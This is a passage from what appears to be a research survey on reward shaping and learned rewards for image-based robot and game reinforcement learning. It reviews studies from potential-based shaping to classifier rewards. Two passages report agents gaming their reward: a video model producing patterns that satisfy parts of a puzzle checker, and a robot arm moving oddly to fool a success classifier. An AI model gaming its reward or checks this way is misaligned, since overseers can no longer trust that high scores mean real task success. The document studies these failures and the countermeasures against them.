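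The reward came from a potential. Hard-coded detectors determined which stage the task had reached, and the potential was γⁿ, where n is the number of stages left. With γ = 0.7, it is 0.49 when both blocks are on the table, 0.7 when one is in the gripper and 1 when the stack is finished. A correct pick earns 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.49 = 0, and a wasted action at the start earns 0.7 × 0.49 − 0.49 = −0.147. The best action always earns zero and any other action earns less, which is the ideal case described earlier for Φ = V\*. (The potential of 1 at the end also serves as the reward for success, so it does not have to be zero.)

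The agent often chose the wrong kind of action. With both blocks on the table, the correct Q-values are 0 for the best pick and −0.147 for the best place, but the agent's estimates were almost equal, at −0.073 and −0.090. It had learned to act on red pixels, but not to place when one block is visible and pick when two are. When Camacho and colleagues gave the network the current stage as an extra input, the estimates became −0.021 and −0.152, and the agent learned the task well.

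Further experiments used different blocks with the same kind of reward. Making one block green helped only somewhat. When one block was larger than the other, the agent learned without being told the stage. It also learned when the simulator changed the blocks' colour as soon as the gripper held one, which made the stage easy to see. In a longer task with three blocks, an agent with both shaping and the stage as input learned a good policy in 2,000 training updates, while an agent with shaping alone needed 10,000 to learn an acceptable one.

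This experiment comes closest to showing that images themselves can make it hard to learn from a shaped reward. The image contained the necessary information in every version, and the reward was exact, but the network failed to pick out the few pixels that mattered.

### A target hidden behind the arm

In *A Study on Dense and Sparse (Visual) Rewards in Robot Policy Learning*, Mohtasib, Neumann and Cuayáhuitl (2021) instead changed the source of the reward in four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum upright, reaching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher), pushing an object to a target (Pusher), and reaching a target with a model of the Fetch robot.

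Two of the rewards came from the simulator's exact state. The dense one was minus the distance to the target, or minus the tilt of the pendulum, and the sparse one depended only on whether the agent had succeeded. For the other two rewards, a network estimated the probability P of success from a camera image. The visual dense reward was 2P − 1, and the visual sparse reward was 0 if P was at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise. Mohtasib and colleagues trained the network for each task on ten successful demonstrations, labelling every image as a success or not. The paper mentions images only as the network's input, so the policies probably received exact positions.

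The table gives the network's accuracy on new images and the agents' average success rates, both in per cent. The averages cover the learning algorithms DDPG, TD3 and SAC, but exclude PPO, which failed in nearly every combination.

| Task | Network accuracy | Exact dense | Exact sparse | Visual dense | Visual sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 100 | 98 | 86 | 98 | 71 |
| Pusher | 99 | 93 | 89 | 83 | 79 |
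| Fetch | 95 | 89 | 84 | 65 | 58 |
| Reacher | 87 | 99 | 67 | 47 | 47 |

In the pendulum task, where the camera always shows the pendulum clearly, the visual dense reward worked as well as the exact one. In the other tasks, success fell along with the network's accuracy. Mohtasib and colleagues traced the drop in the two reaching tasks to images in which the arm hid the target, because the network then misjudged whether the arm had reached it. Dense rewards did better than sparse ones overall, whether they came from the simulator or from images, but the visual dense reward had no advantage on Reacher.

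The network in the table had learned to predict both success and how far along the demonstration each image was, and agents also learned better policies from it. In the harder tasks, they succeeded 61.7% of the time, compared with 47.8% for agents that learned from a network trained only to recognise success.

### Milestones in Minecraft

Rewards in the video game Minecraft can use the game's own exact records, as with the block-building agent of Trott and colleagues. In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues rewarded an agent for each type of item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, a tool that takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes to make. An agent that started from random parameters learned almost nothing from these rewards. An agent that first learned to imitate human players from video, and then trained with the same kind of reward, learned to make the pickaxe in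 a small share of its attempts.

In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) instead trained a model on videos of people playing. They used the model's score for how well the agent's recent images matched a written instruction as the reward, which removed the need to write a dense reward for each task.

The later agent DreamerV3, by Hafner and colleagues (2023), learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples. It received a reward of 1 for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond. It learned a model of the game and practised in it, which let it learn more from rare rewards. The milestones are much sparser than a distance reward, but a designer still chose these intermediate steps, and the game's inventory shows without error when the agent has reached one.

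### Partial credit for visual puzzles

*Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* shows how the usefulness of partial credit depends on how often a model already succeeds. The model receives a picture of an unsolved puzzle and an instruction, and generates an 81-frame video that should show the solution step by step. The puzzles are mazes; FlowFree, in which coloured paths must fill the grid and join matching dots without crossing; and Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

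After learning from videos of correct solutions, the model solved 66.1% of the mazes, 2.4% of the FlowFree puzzles and 2.9% of the Sokoban puzzles. It then trained with reinforcement learning, using groups of 16 videos for each puzzle.

With a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, success on mazes rose to 72.9% in 1,000 training steps. The same training left success on FlowFree practically unchanged, at 2.5%. The binary reward also gave little useful signal on Sokoban, again because successes were too rare. If every FlowFree puzzle were equally hard, about a third of the groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success, which should have been enough for some learning. The successes were probably concentrated on a few easy puzzles, leaving nearly all the other groups with none.

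The alternative reward gave partial credit. For FlowFree, it was a weighted sum of four measurements:

- whether the paths joined the right dots (0.15)
- whether the original dots were still in place (0.35)
- whether each colour formed one connected region (0.30)
- how much of the grid the paths filled (0.20)

The Sokoban reward gave half its credit for boxes on their targets and half for the share of moves that obeyed the rules. The success rate rose to 7.9% on FlowFree and 6.1% on Sokoban. On mazes it reached 72.2%, no better than with the binary reward.

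This partial credit is a single score for the whole video and does not come from a potential. It can therefore separate a nearly correct failure from a hopeless one when the method compares total rewards within a group, whereas exact potential-based shaping would give all failed attempts at the same puzzle the same total. However, the model can also score well without solving the puzzle. When the researchers removed a penalty for straying too far from the original model, the trained model produced implausible patterns that satisfied parts of the checker.

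A program could calculate this reward because it had generated the puzzles and stored each grid, the positions of the dots and boxes, and the conditions for success. It could also read each frame as a grid of squares. Few camera images of a real kitchen or workshop could be checked that way.

### Where the reward got its information

In the Habitat and drone studies, shaping worked because a map gave the length of the shortest path, including parts of the route that the agent had not yet seen. In Minecraft and the puzzles, the software already recorded the exact state. A designer without a map or such a record would have to recover the same facts from images before writing the reward.

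The real-robot training by Hundt and colleagues is the clearest exception, since it needed only a gripper sensor and a way to measure the blocks. Blocks in full view of a depth camera are among the easiest scenes to measure. Madhavan and colleagues' box-area reward also needed no map or depth data, only a way to recognise and outline the objects.

Few of these studies isolate images as the cause of a difficulty. Straight-line distance misled the drone just as it had misled agents that were given their exact coordinates. The binary reward failed on FlowFree because successes were rare, which can happen with any kind of input. A direct test would train agents on the same task under all four combinations of policy input and reward, each taken from either images or the exact state. Mohtasib and colleagues changed only the source of the reward, and success dropped when the target was not visible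 to the camera. Camacho and colleagues kept the reward exact, and their agent still failed to identify which stage of the task the image showed.

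## Does shaping hide the information the designer must supply?

The drone in the previous section flew by its depth camera, but its training reward came from a complete map of the obstacles. Someone who watched only the flight might give the learning algorithm too much credit. Some researchers see this as a general problem with shaped rewards. Their argument has five steps:

1. A sparse reward specifies what the designer wants.
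2. A shaped reward also indicates how to get there.
3. That extra knowledge came from a person.
4. When the agent succeeds, part of the result is therefore the designer's, even if the published account credits the learning algorithm.
5. A new task needs new knowledge, so the same algorithm may fail there until somebody supplies it.

Earlier sections support much of this argument. A potential that ranks every next state correctly amounts to a policy, and a team of specialists went through several failed versions of the brick-stacking reward. But the argument combines two claims, that the designer has to supply knowledge and that published results conceal how much, and the first could be true without the second.

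Agrawal (2022) makes a broad version of the first claim in *The Task Specification Problem*, concluding that the main obstacle to building a robot butler is "how humans transfer their knowledge to robots", rather than learning algorithms or hardware. Reward shaping is one way to transfer that knowledge.

The claim about concealment comes from *Position* (Park, Margolis and Agrawal, 2024). Agrawal co-wrote this paper too, so the two are not independent. *Position* uses the term *environment shaping* for all the manual changes that make a task learnable, including changes to the reward, observations, actions, starting states, goals and stopping rules. According to Park and colleagues, roboticists mostly leave the learning algorithm at its usual settings and adjust the environment until the robot learns. Popular benchmarks already include these adjustments, so they "hide the true problem". A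 new algorithm that does well on such a benchmark has not been tested on the task in its original form.

### What one robot hand received from its designers

The actions in a robot-hand benchmark show how much knowledge can sit outside the reward. The simplest action is a torque for each motor. In the benchmark, the network instead chooses a target angle for each joint. A program scales the target to the joint's range, averages it with the previous target and computes

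torque = 3 × (target angle − current angle) − 0.1 × joint speed.

If a joint is 0.2 radians short of its target and moving towards it at 1 radian per second, the torque is 3 × 0.2 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.5. When the joint reaches the target at that speed, the torque is −0.1, which slows it down. The network doesn't have to learn to brake, because the designer chose this formula and the numbers 3 and 0.1.

### Removing the designer's choices one at a time

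Park and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in three simulated tasks: AllegroHand (a robot hand manipulating an object), Humanoid (a two-legged robot), and Anymal (a four-legged robot following movement commands). They undid one choice at a time, trained a new policy, and scored it in an environment without shaping.

| Change | AllegroHand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all shaping kept) | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
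| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Unshaped actions | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Full simulator state as observation | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early stopping | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| Single starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| Single goal | 141,155 | not tested | −2,516 |

With a sparse reward, the hand learned nothing useful, but the humanoid kept 69% of its score. The humanoid depended far more on the shaping of its observations and actions. Its shaped actions were already joint torques and differed from the raw ones only in scale, so scale alone accounted for the difference between scores of 7,554 and 67. Anyone who examined only Humanoid's reward would miss most of what its designers contributed.

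Some of the choices did not help. AllegroHand scored more than three times as high with a single goal, perhaps because the unshaped test also used a single goal. Park and colleagues' figures show no benefit for Anymal from stopping failed attempts early, although they write that this improves performance in all three tasks.

The results also show that the designer's share of a success can't be given as a percentage, because the design choices depend on one another. In AllegroHand, removing any one of the shaped reward, early stopping or varied starting states reduced the score by 100%. Changing the observations reduced it by 95% and changing the actions by 44%, which brings the sum of the five losses to 439%.

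Park and colleagues found the same dependence when they tried to improve an unshaped environment one component at a time, with the human-designed version of each component among the candidates. In all three tasks, this search could still end at a combination that no single change would improve, although better combinations existed.

In all three tasks, these agents learned from the simulator's state rather than camera images, so the experiment shows that hand-made choices matter but not whether they matter more for images. For an image-based task, the designer must also supply the reward program with positions from sensors, a simulator or vision software.

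### When a language model writes the reward

If a program can write the reward, a person may no longer need to supply the knowledge. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave the language model GPT-4 a description of each task and the simulator's source code with the reward removed. GPT-4 wrote 16 candidate rewards, and Eureka trained a policy on each. Eureka then gave GPT-4 the best candidate's score and a record of how each of its reward terms changed during training, and GPT-4 wrote 16 more. Five searches of five rounds each produced 400 candidate rewards per task.

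Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by the benchmark's designers on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, even though the designers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit their own rewards. This is good evidence that a specialist does not have to write the reward by hand.

Park and colleagues then used Eureka to design observations and actions as well as rewards. On the Anymal task, they scored each policy by exp(−distance from the command), so a perfect policy would score 1. The human design scored 0.973. Eureka scored 0.986 when it designed only the reward, 0.967 with only the observations, and 0.982 with only the actions.

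Eureka's score fell to 0.196 when it had to design the reward and observations together. That score corresponds to a constant error of about 1.6, whereas a constant error of 0.03 would give a score of about 0.97. Eureka scored 0.536 when it designed the reward and actions together, and GPT-4 failed to produce working code when it had to design all three. Eureka had therefore matched the human reward in an environment where people had already chosen the observations and actions. But the test covered only one task and one language model.

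A newer system, LIMEN, has done much better at designing observations and rewards together. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both. LIMEN tests 30 designs in turn and uses the results to guide later ones. They tried it on three grid puzzles, a four-legged robot that had to withstand pushes, and a robot arm that had to follow a moving point.

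The best joint designs succeeded in 99%, 99% and 85% of attempts on the easy, medium and hard puzzles, 48% on the push task and 45% on the arm task. When LIMEN could change only the reward, success was 19% on the medium puzzle and 1% on the hard one. When it could change only the observations, the arm never succeeded. Changing the reward alone worked better than joint design on the arm task, with 70% success. Joint design was also unreliable on the hard puzzle, where two of five searches found designs that scored 76% and 69% and the other three stayed below 10%.

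These results weaken the claim that the knowledge must come from a person. Some of it came from the language model's training, and some from trial and error during the search. When Jaswal and colleagues drew 30 designs for each task without any feedback, the average success rate was 2.1% on the medium puzzle and 0.8% on the hard one, so the model did not simply recall a finished answer.

People still had to supply a measure of success, a description of the simulator's state and the set of actions. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) makes a similar point about Eureka, which cannot define good performance on its own. LIMEN also reads exact simulator state, and Jaswal and colleagues leave tasks with camera images to future work.

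Even the measure of success can be partly automated. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, one method that used a vision-language model to evaluate policies, without access to the benchmark's scores, ranked above five of the six published methods. But success is harder to judge from video on some tasks than others. Human ratings of task completion correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on a set of table-top tasks, but only at 0.36 on the simulated care tasks, where success can depend on forces that a video doesn't show.

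### A Minecraft contest with and without hand-written knowledge

In the MineRL contests, each agent had to obtain a diamond in Minecraft using a 64-by-64-pixel image of the game and a list of its possessions. It received a reward for each of twelve milestones, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond, and the highest possible score was 1,571.

*Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (Guss, Milani and colleagues, 2021) describes how the 2020 contest tried to stop entrants from building knowledge of the game into their programs. The rules, published in *NeurIPS 2020* by the contest platform AIcrowd, banned extra rewards for approaching tree-like objects but allowed rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. The organisers also encoded the actions and possessions as lists of 64 numbers so entrants could not write rules about particular items. They then retrained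 the finalists' programs in a version of the game with different textures.

The 2021 contest kept such a restricted track and added an open one, where entrants could write any rules or rewards. *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022) reports that the top three entries averaged 479.3 in the open track and 48.5 in the first round of the restricted one. The team WinOrGoHome entered both, scoring 645.55 in the open track, with diamonds in 21 of 100 attempts, and 22.97 in the final round of the restricted track.

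For the open track, WinOrGoHome designed 20 useful actions, blocked some of them when they made no sense in the game, and wrote a more elaborate reward that reflected which items depend on which. Another team, X3, programmed almost all of its agent's behaviour by hand but had the agent learn to chop down trees. Kanervisto and colleagues explain that this division makes sense because a single if-then rule is enough to craft an item once the agent has the ingredients, but it is hard to write a rule for finding a tree in an image and walking to it.

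The difference in scores can't be attributed to the knowledge alone. Entrants in the restricted track could train on only eight million steps, while WinOrGoHome used about 2.5 billion frames in the open track, roughly 300 times as many. The contest also didn't separate the effect of rewards from that of hand-designed actions.

The restricted track used human knowledge too. The organisers chose the milestones and provided 60 million frames of recorded human play. Guss and colleagues acknowledge that entrants' knowledge of Minecraft also influenced the structure of their algorithms, for example when they divided the task into stages.

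### Every learner needs some prior knowledge

One objection to this argument is that every learning method contains some human knowledge, so finding it in a shaped reward proves little. Designers commonly build image networks on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, and someone must define success even for a success-or-failure reward.

Some of the knowledge a designer supplies is useful for many tasks, and some for only one. The Minecraft rules draw this distinction. A reward for reaching unfamiliar states could also be tried in a kitchen, but a reward for approaching trees could not. The rule that a brick counts as grasped when it is 3 centimetres above the table is also specific to its task. A distance reward falls in between, because the formula is reusable but each new task needs a way to measure the positions.

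This reply makes the argument depend on how much new knowledge a person must supply for each new task, which varies a great deal between shaped rewards. A potential that counts flags in order requires less of this knowledge than one that gives the shortest path from every square.

### Demonstrations and pretrained models carry knowledge too

It also seems unfair to single out shaping. The navigation agent in the previous section, which learned from a success-only reward, had first imitated people. A pretrained model may contain knowledge from millions of people. Replacing the shaped reward with demonstrations changes where the knowledge comes from, but the agent still needs it.

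An agent that needs demonstrations to succeed relies on human input as much as one that needs shaping, so calling sparse rewards purer does not answer this objection.

Sources of knowledge still differ in the effort they require and in how well researchers report them. Someone who can steer a robot can provide demonstrations without expertise in reinforcement learning. Park and colleagues point out that the effort of collecting demonstrations by remote control grows in proportion to the amount of data, whereas the effort of pretraining one model can be shared across many tasks. Researchers often report how many demonstrations they used, as the navigation team did, but seldom how many rewards they tried. The argument therefore supports applying the same accounting to every source of knowledge, not just to shaping.

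### Knowledge used only in training

A designer may reply that only the finished agent matters. The drone flies without its map, and potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. Park and colleagues' definition of good shaping supports this view, because it depends only on how well a policy performs in the unshaped environment. They want to keep shaping but automate it. Knox and colleagues also consider it appropriate to tune a shaping reward by trial and error, since shaping is part of the solution and doesn't change the problem.

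This is a good defence of the finished policy, but not of every claim about how the policy learned. A company that needs a drone to fly through forests can treat the map as a training aid, but a researcher who claims that an algorithm can learn to fly from depth images has to count the map as part of what the training required. Anyone repeating the training in an unmapped forest will have to make a map or find another reward.

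Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned with one algorithm tends to favour that algorithm in comparisons with others. If a team tunes a reward for weeks with PPO and then runs a rival method once on the same reward, a higher score for PPO may reflect the tuning.

### A published reward is open to inspection

The last objection is that a reward function is a short program, so publishing it leaves nothing hidden. This is partly true. Park and colleagues could list the choices in their three benchmarks because the code was public, and a reader can learn more about a designer's intentions from a reward function than from the weights of a pretrained network.

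Many published accounts are incomplete. Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for missing details on nine of the ten driving papers they reviewed. Even complete code shows only the version that worked. The robot hand's code contains the numbers 3 and 0.1, but not the values that failed. Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, so failed versions usually exist.

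Park and colleagues make the same complaint about robotics papers, many of which describe the final environment without a procedure that others could repeat on a new robot or task. A reader can copy the result but can't estimate how much work the next task will take. Shaping therefore hides the effort behind the reward more than it hides the reward itself.

### What a fair report would include

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a standard document that records what a reinforcement learning system optimises and the design choices behind it. To show how much the designer contributed, such a document would need to include:

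- the task reward and the shaping reward, listed separately, with final scores on the task reward alone
- the results of removing each manual choice, and of removing all of them together
- every source of information the reward program used, such as maps, sensors or simulator state
- the number of rewards tried, including failures, with the working hours and training runs they took
- any demonstrations or pretrained models, and the amount of data behind them
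- the algorithm and settings used to tune the reward, and how much tuning the competing methods received

For a reward written by a language model, the list should also cover the measure of success, the documentation the model received and the parts of the environment that people had already shaped. Jaswal and colleagues report much of this for LIMEN. They publish their prompts, show how often the search stalled on the hard puzzle, and report that a search cost $3 to $11 for the language model and used one to seven hours of graphics processor time.

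Working hours are harder to compare, because a reward that takes a newcomer a month to design may take an experienced designer an afternoon. Park and colleagues suggest that benchmarks offer each task both with and without a reward shaped by humans, and measure the total expense of teaching the task to a robot. A team could also apply its finished method to a second task and record everything it had to change before the agent learned.

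## What image-based learning uses in place of hand-written shaping

Without a hand-written shaping reward, some teams keep the success-or-failure reward and make success easier to reach. Others train a model to compute a graded reward from the camera images. Either way, people usually supply photographs, demonstrations or yes-or-no answers instead of formulas.

### Treating a failure as a success at another goal

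Goal relabelling, the method behind *Hindsight Experience Replay*, needs a policy that takes the goal as an input along with its observations. Suppose a robot arm has to push a block to the left corner of the table but pushes it to the right edge. The program stores the attempt as a failure. It also stores a copy with the right edge as the goal and recomputes the rewards, so the last step counts as a success. The learner can use this copy because Q-learning and similar methods can learn about one goal from actions the agent took while pursuing another. After many attempts, the network has examples of pushing the block to many places and can start to generalise to the left corner.

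The extra successes require no human effort, but the program needs a rule to decide whether a given outcome matches a given goal. A distance test is enough when exact positions are available, but a rule for images is hard to write, which is why Lin and colleagues accepted only exact matches. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (Vasan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes relabelling as limited in vision-based tasks. It notes that a 2018 extension to images could handle reaching and pushing, but restricted the camera setup and worked only for movements in a plane.

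Relabelling also can't help an arm that never touches the block, because every new goal then shows the block where it started.

### A constant penalty on four real robots

Vasan and colleagues gave their robots a reward of −1 at every step until the robots reached the goal, which ended the attempt. The total reward is minus the number of steps, so the best policy is the fastest one. They used no relabelling, demonstrations or shaping.

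The first test used a simulated two-joint arm, and the agents were given its exact position. There were three groups of 30 agents. One group received the constant penalty, another received minus the distance to the target and 1 per step inside it, and the third received 1 per step inside the target and 0 elsewhere.

Learning was fastest with the distance reward, and slower and more variable with the constant penalty. But the penalty produced the best final policies. They reached a large target in 18.5 steps on average, compared with 56.9 for the distance reward and 49.6 for the contact reward. With a small target, the averages were 43.0 steps for the penalty, 70.2 for the distance reward and 72.4 for the contact reward.

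It is not obvious why the penalty beat the contact reward. At the discount factor they used, γ = 0.99, an arm that enters the target after t steps and stays there earns 100γᵗ from the contact reward, ignoring the time limit. Under the penalty it earns

−(1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) = 100γᵗ − 100.

The two differ by a constant, so they favour early arrival equally. The penalty's advantage must come from how the agents learned or from the stopping rule, which required the arm to be almost at rest. The comparison doesn't separate these explanations.

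The agent still has to reach the goal by chance at first. Vasan and colleagues could predict whether learning would succeed by running the untrained policy for 20,000 steps and counting how often it hit the goal. They treated ten hits as enough. Their learner stores the last 100,000 steps and draws 256 of them for each update. At ten hits per 20,000 steps, the store contains about 50 hits, so roughly one update in eight includes a success. At one hit per 20,000 steps, about one update in 78 would include one.

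The number of hits depends heavily on the time limit after which the program moves the agent to a new starting position. In a simulated task where the agent must swing a ball into a cup, the untrained policy averaged 47 hits with a limit of 10 steps and fewer than one with a limit of 5,000. During a long attempt, the agent can get stuck somewhere uninformative. Changing the limit does not change the task here, because penalties keep accumulating across restarts until the agent reaches the goal.

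Vasan and colleagues then trained four real robots from camera images, starting from random policies. The table gives the average number of hits by the untrained policy and the robot time used for training.

| Robot | An attempt succeeds when | Hits in 20,000 steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm | A bean bag covers over 12% of the image | 7.8–13.0, depending on the time limit | 1.1 |
| UR5 arm | A red target on a screen covers over 1.5% of the image | 14.4 | 1.1 |
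| Create, a mobile robot | A green sticky note covers at least 20% of the image | 18.8 | 1.25 |
| Vector, a small mobile robot | Its charger's symbol is centred and covers about 25% of the image | 11.0 | 4.4 |

All four learned their task in five independent runs. The paper gives the training time as two to three hours, although Vector needed more. The hours in the table exclude resets and battery charging.

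This is good evidence that image-based learning does not always need shaping, but the tasks were well suited to the method. Each robot had to approach a conspicuous target, which a program could detect by counting coloured pixels or finding a symbol. A random policy reached the target about a dozen times in 13 to 33 minutes. The arm that had to stack bricks never succeeded with a success-or-failure reward alone, and counting a random policy's successes would have revealed the problem before training began.

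### People who demonstrate and correct

When a robot never succeeds through random exploration, a person can steer it to success. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this approach to train robot arms that rely on camera images to assemble computer parts and furniture. They decided against reward shaping because it is specific to each task, takes a long time to design and is not feasible for some complex tasks.

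In the HIL-SERL system, an operator first takes around five minutes to steer the robot and collect about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. A classifier trained on these images then supplies the reward, which is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with a small penalty for using the gripper in tasks that involve grasping. The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate, and the operator collects extra images if it misclassifies any.

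The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator takes over with a hand controller when the robot gets stuck. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and corrections, so the learner trains on successful behaviour from the start. Luo and colleagues advise against long corrections that repeatedly finish the task for the robot, because these can make its value estimates too high.

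The table compares HIL-SERL with imitation learning, in which the policy only copies what people do. Success rates are percentages of 100 trials per task.

| Task | Training hours | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 100 |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
| Fitting a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41 | 100 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 100 |
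| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2 | 100 |

HIL-SERL also scored 100% on the remaining tasks, though a perfect score in 100 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. On these tasks, the imitation learner had as many attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar amount of human help. HIL-SERL's policies were faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation learner. A discounted reward favours early success, whereas imitation learning doesn't reward finishing faster than the demonstrator.

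Without demonstrations or corrections from a human operator, success was 0% on all three tasks tested. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it was 100% for flipping an object in a pan, 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard. In this system, the operator's judgement about when and how to step in provides much of the guidance that a shaping reward would otherwise give. Each new task requires an operator's attention for an hour or more.

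More recent systems try to learn more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that HIL-SERL stores corrections as data but does not use the operator's judgement that the robot was doing something wrong. Its method assigns lower values to up to ten of the robot's actions before each correction than to the action recommended by a policy learned from successful human behaviour. The operator can also mark a state as unrecoverable.

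ReF-HIL also separately estimates the value of successful human behaviour and penalises the main critic whenever its estimates fall below these values. This is similar to using a potential to set initial value estimates, except that the values come from demonstrations and corrections. On five real tasks, including gear assembly and unscrewing a bottle cap, ReF-HIL reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training. Final success rates were between 91.7% and 100%.

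### Starting from a pretrained robot policy

Demonstrations can also be shared across tasks. A vision-language-action model is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It is first trained on demonstrations of many tasks, then fine-tuned on a particular task with reinforcement learning. The reward is usually 1 for success and 0 otherwise, as *PF-RL* (2026) defines the problem.

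*Z-1* (2026) fine-tuned such a model, π0.5, on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. Training on public demonstrations gave an average success rate of 67.4%, and reinforcement learning with a form of GRPO raised it to 80.6%. If every task were equally hard, then at the initial rate all the attempts in a group of eight would succeed only about 4% of the time and would practically never all fail. Nearly every group would therefore contain the mix of successes and failures that GRPO learns from.

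Fine-tuning has produced large gains on real robots too. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), average success over four tasks rose from 43.4% after imitation to 75.1% after reinforcement learning, compared with 61.4% for π0.5. Gains on individual tasks ranged from 5 to 50 percentage points, with the smallest on a task the policy had almost mastered already. The training used feedback from a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, so this result doesn't show what success labels alone can achieve.

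Other systems combine pretrained models with human correction. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes ConRFT, which mixes imitation with Q-learning, and HAPO, which uses corrections to steer the model away from poor movements. It criticizes these systems for using reinforcement learning for the entire task, including parts that might not need it, and for not explicitly addressing robustness to visual changes.

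The information that hand-written shaping would have supplied now comes mostly from the pretraining demonstrations. One public collection, BridgeData V2, for example, has more than 60,000 recorded attempts. A team with a new task can reuse this work, but only if the pretrained policy already succeeds at that task some of the time.

### A classifier trained on pictures of success

HIL-SERL's reward came from a classifier, and researchers had already found such rewards easy to exploit. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0, even though the object was not on the marker. The classifier's failure examples had included nothing like this movement.

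Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, combined two ways to keep the robot from fooling the classifier. One is to keep retraining the classifier with the robot's own images as examples of failure. If the robot finds a pose that fools the classifier, images of that pose soon enter the training data as failures, and the reward for it falls. The program also labels the robot's real successes as failures, but the user's pictures of success counteract this. Training continues until the classifier can no longer tell the robot's images from the user's. An earlier version of this method, called VICE, needed thousands of pictures of success.

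The other safeguard is to ask a person whether an image shows success. At regular intervals, the program looks through the images collected since the last question and picks the one that the classifier rates most likely to show success. The user then answers yes or no. Singh and colleagues found that asking about the images whose classification is least certain, a common approach in active learning, worked poorly. An agent exploits images that the classifier wrongly accepts, and these are among the highest-scoring images.

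The reward for an image is based on log p, where p is the image's estimated probability of success. A rise in p from 0.001 to 0.01 adds as much reward as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so the agent can receive useful feedback long before it completes the task. However, a neural network's estimates often jump abruptly between failure and success. To smooth the transition, Singh and colleagues also trained the classifier on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

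The method was tested on a real robot arm whose only input was colour images. For each task, the user supplied 80 pictures of successful outcomes. The table shows success rates, in per cent, over ten trials.

| Task | Questions | Training hours | Both safeguards | Questions only | Retraining only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 1.5 | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
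| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The user labelled only 0.2% to 0.4% of the steps in training. A plain classifier without the safeguards failed on every task. The learned reward could also express goals that are hard to write as a distance, such as putting the book into any empty slot, where the robot usually chose the nearest. In the cloth task, a hand-written reward for moving the gripper to its final position made the robot move straight there without draping the cloth over the box.

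In simulation, the method sometimes did better than training on the true success-or-failure reward. On a door-opening task, it succeeded almost every time in all five runs, while training on the true reward failed in all but one. The true reward was always accurate, but it gave no feedback before the first success.

### Models that score progress

A progress reward model is trained to score how far a task has advanced, whereas a success classifier gives graded feedback only as a side effect. Most progress reward models learn from the order of frames in demonstration videos, on the assumption that later frames show more progress. Krack and colleagues object that this ties the score to one way of doing the task and leaves it undefined in states the demonstrator did not visit. For example, an expert arm may move away from a drawer before pushing it shut, and a model that learns from frame order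 would reward moving away.

Demonstrations also contain few failures, and Krack and colleagues describe three newer models designed to make up for this. ReWiND trains on reversed videos, which show progress being undone. Robometer also trains the model to rank expert attempts above failed or clumsy ones. RoboReward pairs videos with changed instructions, so that a successful attempt at one task becomes a failed or partial attempt at another.

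Krack and colleagues' own model, Rewarding DINO, learns from hand-written rewards in a simulator. They recorded 770 attempts at 24 tasks, mixing expert and random movements, and calculated the simulator's reward at each step. During training, the program draws two moments from the same task and penalises the model by

log(1 + exp(−yΔs/τ)),

where Δs is the difference between the two scores, y is 1 if the first moment has the higher true reward and −1 if the second does, and τ is a setting, here 2. If the first is better and scores 2 points higher, the penalty is about 0.31. If it scores 2 points lower, the penalty is about 1.31. The model therefore learns to put moments in the right order, and the exact size of the reward doesn't matter. An existing image network processes the camera views, so only a small network on top needs training.

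On new attempts at the training tasks, the model ordered more than 80% of pairs correctly when their true rewards differed by between 6% and 70% of the full range. Accuracy fell for larger differences, partly because images taken just before and just after an object slips from the gripper can look alike. The model was also much less accurate on random attempts than on expert ones, which is a serious weakness because an agent behaves almost randomly at the start of training, when the score matters most.

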